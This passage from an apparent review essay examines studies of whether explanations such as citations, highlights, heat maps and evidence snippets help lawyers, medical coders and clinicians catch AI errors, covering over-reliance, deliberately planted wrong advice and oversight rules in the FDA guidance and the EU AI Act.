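Based on the assistant's accuracy, about 106 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes but accepted some of them. Students without the assistant tended to do slightly better on the same items, which indicates some over-reliance. Worledge and colleagues show the counts for each requirement only in a chart and describe the differences as small. The two groups were also made up of different people, so the comparison cannot show whether a particular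 student would have got an item right without the assistant.

If students caught more than half of the 106 wrong recommendations, they accepted at most 52, so at least 39 of their 91 errors came from overruling correct recommendations rather than from over-reliance. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were not statistically significant.

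The experiment cannot show whether the citations helped, because one group saw recommendations and citations together and the other saw neither. The assisted group's screen also displayed the original lender and the account number, which the assistant had identified. The recommendations alone might have produced the whole improvement, and the citations might have increased or reduced over-reliance. Most of the significant time savings were on requirements where students had to search through many pages, so the main benefit may have been finding the right page. Separating these effects would require a third group that saw recommendations without citations, and perhaps a fourth that saw the cited passages without recommendations.

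The ten-minute limit also complicates the results, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as "satisfied". About 94% of requirements were satisfied, so students usually got credit for a correct answer on those they had not finished. Students without the assistant worked more slowly and so probably left more unfinished. If so, the rule made them look more accurate but worse at finding defects. The paper does not report how many requirements were unfinished, but the effect was probably small, because students without the assistant averaged about 49 seconds on each of the seven requirements, or just under six minutes per case.

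Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the defendant's name affected the assistant. They took 155 cases and replaced the name throughout each file with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men, producing eight versions of each case. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 points between any two groups they compared, and a statistical test ruled out differences of more than 2 points. This is reassuring, but individual recommendations could still have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average. The researchers also left addresses and spending patterns unchanged, and did not examine whether the students treated defendants differently.

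### Highlights on court documents

Several earlier studies isolate the effect of highlights better because they compared people with and without highlights on otherwise similar tasks, but their results seem to conflict.

In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), Norkute, Herger and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, studied two experienced editors, both trained lawyers, who check machine-written summaries of lawsuits. They tested two kinds of highlighting in the lawsuit text. One shaded words according to the summarising network's attention weights, and the other marked the sentences whose wording best matched the summary. They compared each kind with unhighlighted text, using 22 cases per condition. The median time per case was 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without highlights. The sentence highlights saved almost no time. Both editors agreed that they trusted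 the summaries with attention highlights but were neutral with sentence highlights.

These time savings are uncertain. One editor's median time without highlights was 132 seconds in the first round and 72 seconds in the second, so the cases or the editor's familiarity with the task made as much difference as the highlights did. More importantly, Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries. In an earlier blind test, editors judged only about 75% of the machine's summaries publishable with minor edits, so there were probably errors to find. The editors may have worked faster because the highlights helped them check the summaries, or because they checked less.

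Some of the editors' comments suggest the second possibility. One editor saw only light shading and no mention of injuries, and felt confident that the shading would have caught any. But the network read only about the first 4,800 words and punctuation marks of each lawsuit. The software gave the rest an attention score of zero, so an injury mentioned later would not have been shaded. With the sentence highlights, the editors felt they had to check both the highlight and the summary, which took longer but may have been safer. However, an editor used the attention highlights to correct a summary that had described an insurance dispute as a car accident case.

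In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) tested attention highlights from a network that predicted legal decisions on 61 people. The highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy, though a study of that size could miss a small effect.

The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A highlight can help an editor check whether a summary correctly describes an injury, because the editor mainly needs to find the right passage. Someone predicting a decision also has to judge how strong the facts are and how the law applies to them, which a highlight does not help with. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (2020), Branting argues that useful explanations have to refer to legal concepts or to facts of the case. In disputes over internet addresses, for example, a system could first predict whether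 the address contains the complainant's whole trademark, then use that fact to predict the outcome. A lawyer could check the first prediction, but Branting leaves studies with litigants and adjudicators to future research.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, measured which parts of a legal document people spent time on. They had 206 law students answer questions about three lawsuits. Every student saw a summary, and one group also saw attention highlights, both of the same type that Norkute and colleagues used. Once per second, software recorded which lines were on the screen. Both groups divided their time across each document in almost the same way, and neither spent its time mainly on the passages the network weighted most. In one of the three lawsuits, students with highlights seemed to move through the text at a more even pace.

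Nielsen and colleagues go too far when they take this as a sign that highlights need not lead lawyers to give up their own judgement. Editors had already judged all the summaries acceptable, so students had no seriously wrong output to accept or reject. Students also may not have carefully read every line that appeared on the screen, and a student can look at the right paragraph and still accept a wrong statement about it.

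The result concerns shares of reading time, so it is compatible with faster work. A student who reads every part of a document in half the time still gives each part the same share. *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that highlights reduced completion time by 30% compared with no AI assistance, again with 206 law students. Worledge and colleagues note that this study found no measurable drop in quality, and that summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights can therefore make some legal reading faster, but none of these studies reports how often people accepted the model's mistakes with highlights and without them.

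### Passages behind a "responsive" label

A good explanation could save document reviewers a lot of reading, because a single passage can make a long document responsive. Mahoney and colleagues divide each flagged document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words and score them in three ways. They run the classifier on the snippet alone, add up the weights of its most important words, and measure the percentage drop in the document's score when they remove the snippet.

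One of their examples is an email chain from the office of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, which they scored with a classifier trained to find discussions of manatee protection. The document scored 34.82 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, so the classifier labelled it not responsive. But a snippet about boat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95 alone, and removing it lowered the document's score by 92%, to 2.92. The chain was about manatees, but a long discussion of administrative matters had lowered its overall score.

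A litigation team could search the documents a classifier discarded for high-scoring snippets and have a lawyer read those. This is a promising way to find documents the classifier missed. Mahoney and colleagues saw similar examples in real cases, but they do not report how many missed documents the method finds or how many false alarms it produces.

Their main experiment tested whether the snippets matched passages that lawyers had marked. It used about 24,000 responsive documents from a finished case and a logistic regression model, which is much simpler than an encoder. A snippet counted as a match if it overlapped the marked passage by more than half the length of the shorter text. Among documents that the model flagged, the best 50-word snippet matched the lawyer's passage 34% of the time, and at least one of the top five matched 67% of the time. The best 200-word snippet matched 54%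 of the time but gave the lawyer four times as much to read.

Mahoney and colleagues conclude that, for at least a third of the documents, lawyers could confirm responsiveness from a 50-word snippet. But a lawyer does not know in advance which third. In the lawsuit described at the start, the model flagged 8,000 documents, of which 4,000 were responsive. If the snippet showed the responsive passage in 34% of those, about 2,640 responsive documents would come with an unconvincing snippet, as would most of the 4,000 wrongly flagged ones. A lawyer who rejected every document with an unconvincing snippet would discard most of the evidence. (The real loss would probably be smaller, since many documents contain more than one responsive passage.)

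The experiment measured matches only in truly responsive documents, and no lawyers used the snippets to make decisions. It therefore provides no evidence on whether snippets help lawyers recognise a wrong label. Nielsen and colleagues mention another study of legal classification that asked people to rate highlights from different methods, but it did not examine how the highlights affected their work. A direct test would give lawyers a mix of correct and incorrect flags, with and without the snippets, and count how many of each kind they accepted.

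### Trials with lawyers and judges

Most of the experiments above used law students, who may rely on a model differently from experienced reviewers. Studies with practising lawyers are often small. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which four intellectual property lawyers used a language model to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the study did not quantify any change in accuracy.

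A larger trial from the same year also used students. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with a tool that draws on legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both AI tools significantly improved the quality of the work. But people can produce better work on average and still accept the tool's errors more often, as in the invented example above.

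There is more evidence on how judges respond to automated risk assessments, which often estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), concludes that these tools have at most a very modest effect on decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It cites a study in which the recommendations influenced decisions less over time. However, judges could still rely too much on a tool in the cases where it is wrong, even if its average effect is small. A judge may also respond differently to a persuasive explanation with quotations than to a risk score.

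Courts have told lawyers to check AI-assisted filings carefully after AI-invented material appeared in more than 1,500 cases. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers cannot know how much checking is enough without evidence on "how often, how badly, and how detectably" these tools fail, and that existing research provides almost none of it. A year-long study that Worledge and colleagues are planning with the Los Angeles court may provide some of that evidence for court staff reviewing default judgments.

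## Whether explanations help clinicians and medical coders catch errors

Researchers have run larger experiments with clinicians than with lawyers, and in several they deliberately gave participants wrong advice. This makes over-reliance easier to measure, because the researchers know which advice participants should have rejected. But few of these experiments involved software that reads clinical notes, and the best tests of explanations used X-rays or antidepressant recommendations.

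### Biased advice about emergency calls

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether advice from a biased language model leads people to make biased decisions. They had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

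One group worked without AI. The other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an older language model. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 short sentences made the biased version recommend calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The advice also came in two forms. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a notice that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or no notice if the model favoured medical help.

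The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% intervals. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American vs Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
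| Non-experts, African-American vs Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Neither group showed a clear bias without AI, but both did when given biased instructions, and clinical training did little to prevent this. If clinicians called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation.

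Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. Chance could explain the difference between the clinicians' ratios for race, 1.54 and 1.12, so how often people followed the advice is stronger evidence. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high (1.81–4.40) when the biased model's output was an instruction to call, and 0.87 times as high (0.57–1.33) when it was only a flag, so the flag had no detectable effect.

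Flags also seemed to weaken the influence of the unbiased model, from an odds ratio of 2.74 to 1.57. The researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether people who ignored the flags handled the emergencies better. Participants also received no explanations, so the result is about how to word advice. The summaries mentioned race and religion openly (one man had taken no alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim"), which may have made participants more wary.

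### Medical coders and supporting evidence

In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022), six certified coders and two people without coding experience rated snippets of MIMIC-III discharge summaries. A program had used a neural network to predict ICD codes from the summaries and had picked a snippet of about 14 words to support each code. The researchers compared snippets picked using the network's attention weights with snippets picked using the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate the network's scores for each code.

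The raters judged snippets for 3,813 predicted codes. These are the percentages that they considered informative or highly informative:

| Raters | Attention weights (%) | Imitating linear model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified coders | 62.3 | 9.4 |
| People without coding experience | 79.8 | 57.3 |

People without coding experience accepted six times as many of the linear model's snippets as the professionals did. A hospital should therefore not assume that a junior employee can check codes just because the software shows its evidence. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that their system still requires professional coders.

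Like the comparisons of highlights with coders' own markings, these ratings measure plausibility. Raters saw a code's description and a snippet, and judged whether the snippet explained the code, not whether the code was right for the patient. The paper does not report how many of the 3,813 codes were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test coders working with the system.

*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test with a system for Chinese hospital records. The system finds candidate codes for each diagnosis and splits the meaning of each code into parts, such as the cause of the disease and its location in the body. It then searches the record for sentences that support those parts, discards weak matches, and recommends the code if the remaining evidence is sufficient.

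Two novice coders, with less than two years' experience, and two intermediate coders, with two to five years', coded 100 records under three conditions: with MKE-Coder, with a rival code-recommending program called MSMN, and without either program. They took a three-week break between conditions so that they would forget the records. Two coders with more experience supplied the correct codes. The table shows the improvement with MKE-Coder.

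| Coders | Accuracy, vs MSMN / vs alone | Speed, vs MSMN / vs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | +6.66% / +8.65% | +26.02% / +34.15% |
| Intermediate | +3.30% / +3.35% | +33.00% / +37.38% |

MKE-Coder's better recommendations could have produced the improvement over MSMN even without the displayed evidence, since its accuracy on the full test set was 74.3%, compared with 68.5% for MSMN. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with two coders at each level, one person's habits could have shifted the averages considerably.

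You and colleagues do not report how often coders accepted wrong recommendations, but their other findings suggest a risk. The intermediate coders judged that almost half of the evidence sets fully supported the code, which the paper defines as letting a coder skip the rest of the record. Only 3.84% gave no adequate support. However, MKE-Coder searches for sentences that match a code, so its evidence, like the quotations discussed earlier, could omit a later finding that rules out the diagnosis. Coders also reported that the evidence made them trust the system more and tolerate its mistakes more. This may help a hospital introduce the software, but it does not show that coders will catch more errors.

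### Heat maps on X-rays and reasons for antidepressants

Two larger experiments isolate the effect of explanations much better, although neither involved text mining. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

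Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, in the form of heat maps that shade the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

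| Model | Prediction only (95% interval) | Prediction and heat map (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 points lost.

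*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, helps explain why. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia and then distrust the prediction. Highlighting words might make such errors easier to catch, except when the misleading word looks plausible, as "acyclovir" did for shingles.

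A smaller study of images also found little extra benefit from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers asked 220 clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients based on short written descriptions. They made up the AI recommendations and made one in three wrong. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a view of the AI's overall accuracy.

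Five experts rated every drug for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). Clinicians without AI scored an average of 0.357 (0.333–0.381). Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, and wrong ones lowered it to 0.299. The next table gives the scores for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation (95% interval) | Wrong recommendation (95% interval) |
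|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Statement that the AI uses diagnosis codes | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Four influential facts from the patient's history | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Prescribing rules that apply to the patient | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |

When the recommendation was wrong, the score was lowest with a list of influential facts, the explanation closest to highlights on a note. That score was significantly lower than the score without AI, but not significantly lower than the score for wrong recommendations without an explanation, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation itself did harm. Prescribing rules had the highest score with wrong recommendations, perhaps because a psychiatrist can compare a rule with the recommended drug, but that difference was not significant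 either.

Participants may not have taken the task very seriously. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them online over two days, and without AI the participants scored below a "fair" choice on average. The experts' preferences may also differ from ordinary practice. Someone who followed every correct recommendation would have scored 1 on those cases, so most participants largely ignored the advice. Doctors who choose to consult a tool may rely on it more.

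*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it could not reveal over-reliance, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

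Doctors who saw error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Over-reliance may not account for the whole gap, because the other doctors had correct advice on the same three cases. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. A group without AI would have made it possible to separate the two, as the baseline did in the X-ray study.

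The trial also did not compare different explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research on doctors who use language models has mostly examined whether the models' diagnoses are correct and neglected how the models' explanations influence doctors' decisions.

Results from a cardiology trial are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant invented facts in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Doctors overseeing the model usually noticed such errors, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the inventions were minor, such as assuming the patient's sex or reporting a feature that the heart scan did not mention. A doctor can check such claims against the record, whereas recognising a wrong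 diagnosis takes more judgement. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any inventions they missed.

### Remedies for over-reliance

A common suggestion is that doctors should decide before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who gave their own diagnoses first scored 82%, a difference of 3.0 points that could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

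This is weak evidence against having doctors decide before they see the AI's analysis. Deciding first should help mainly when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors and the AI scored close to 90% by itself, so following it was usually a good strategy. Among the doctors who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. With a less accurate model, scores would probably fall in a larger share of cases.

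A doctor who decides first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first and 3% of those where the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid this problem by generating the AI's analysis before showing the AI the doctor's.

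Another remedy is to show evidence against a label as well as for it. A coding program could display "CT negative for embolism" beside a suggested code for pulmonary embolism. Everett and colleagues' system similarly gave doctors a table of the evidence for and against each diagnosis. They point out that doctors improved significantly with this system, whereas an earlier trial of ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases found no significant improvement. But the new system differed in several ways, including its critique of the doctor's reasoning, and every doctor in the trial had access to the table. The separate benefit of showing conflicting evidence is therefore unknown.

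Training clinicians is the easiest remedy for a hospital to adopt, but there is little evidence that it works. In the ChatGPT trial, the 20-hour course did not prevent harm. It may have reduced the harm, but only a comparison with untrained doctors could show that. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But clinicians with more familiarity were less accurate, perhaps because they rejected good advice as well as bad.

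Clinical experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

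The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a trial that warned doctors about doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

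The two cues appeared together, so either could have produced the gain. The reported average also combines correct and wrong recommendations, and a yellow or red light on correct advice could lead a doctor to reject it. More importantly, other language models may be worse at spotting errors that ChatGPT makes by itself than errors a researcher has planted in its answer, because models trained on similar text can share misconceptions.

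An encoder could flag doubtful cases using its own probabilities, without other models. That would help when the encoder is uncertain about a note, but not when a misleading cue makes it confidently wrong.

### Rules that rely on professional review

American and European rules both treat review by a professional as a safeguard. Malcom and Smith report that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance calls on developers to make an AI model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues ran their experiment partly because nobody had established that such explanations reduce the harm from a model's errors.

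The same idea helps determine which software the FDA regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program like the one in the X-ray study could not qualify, though one that reads clinical notes might. The exemption therefore relies on professional review for software that reads clinical notes, where direct evidence about explanations is scarcest.

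Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

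Adding a highlight or heat map and a button to reject the prediction, as a developer might do to satisfy such rules, may not stop a biased model from causing errors. The clinicians in the X-ray study could inspect the heat maps and overrule the model, but the biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points.
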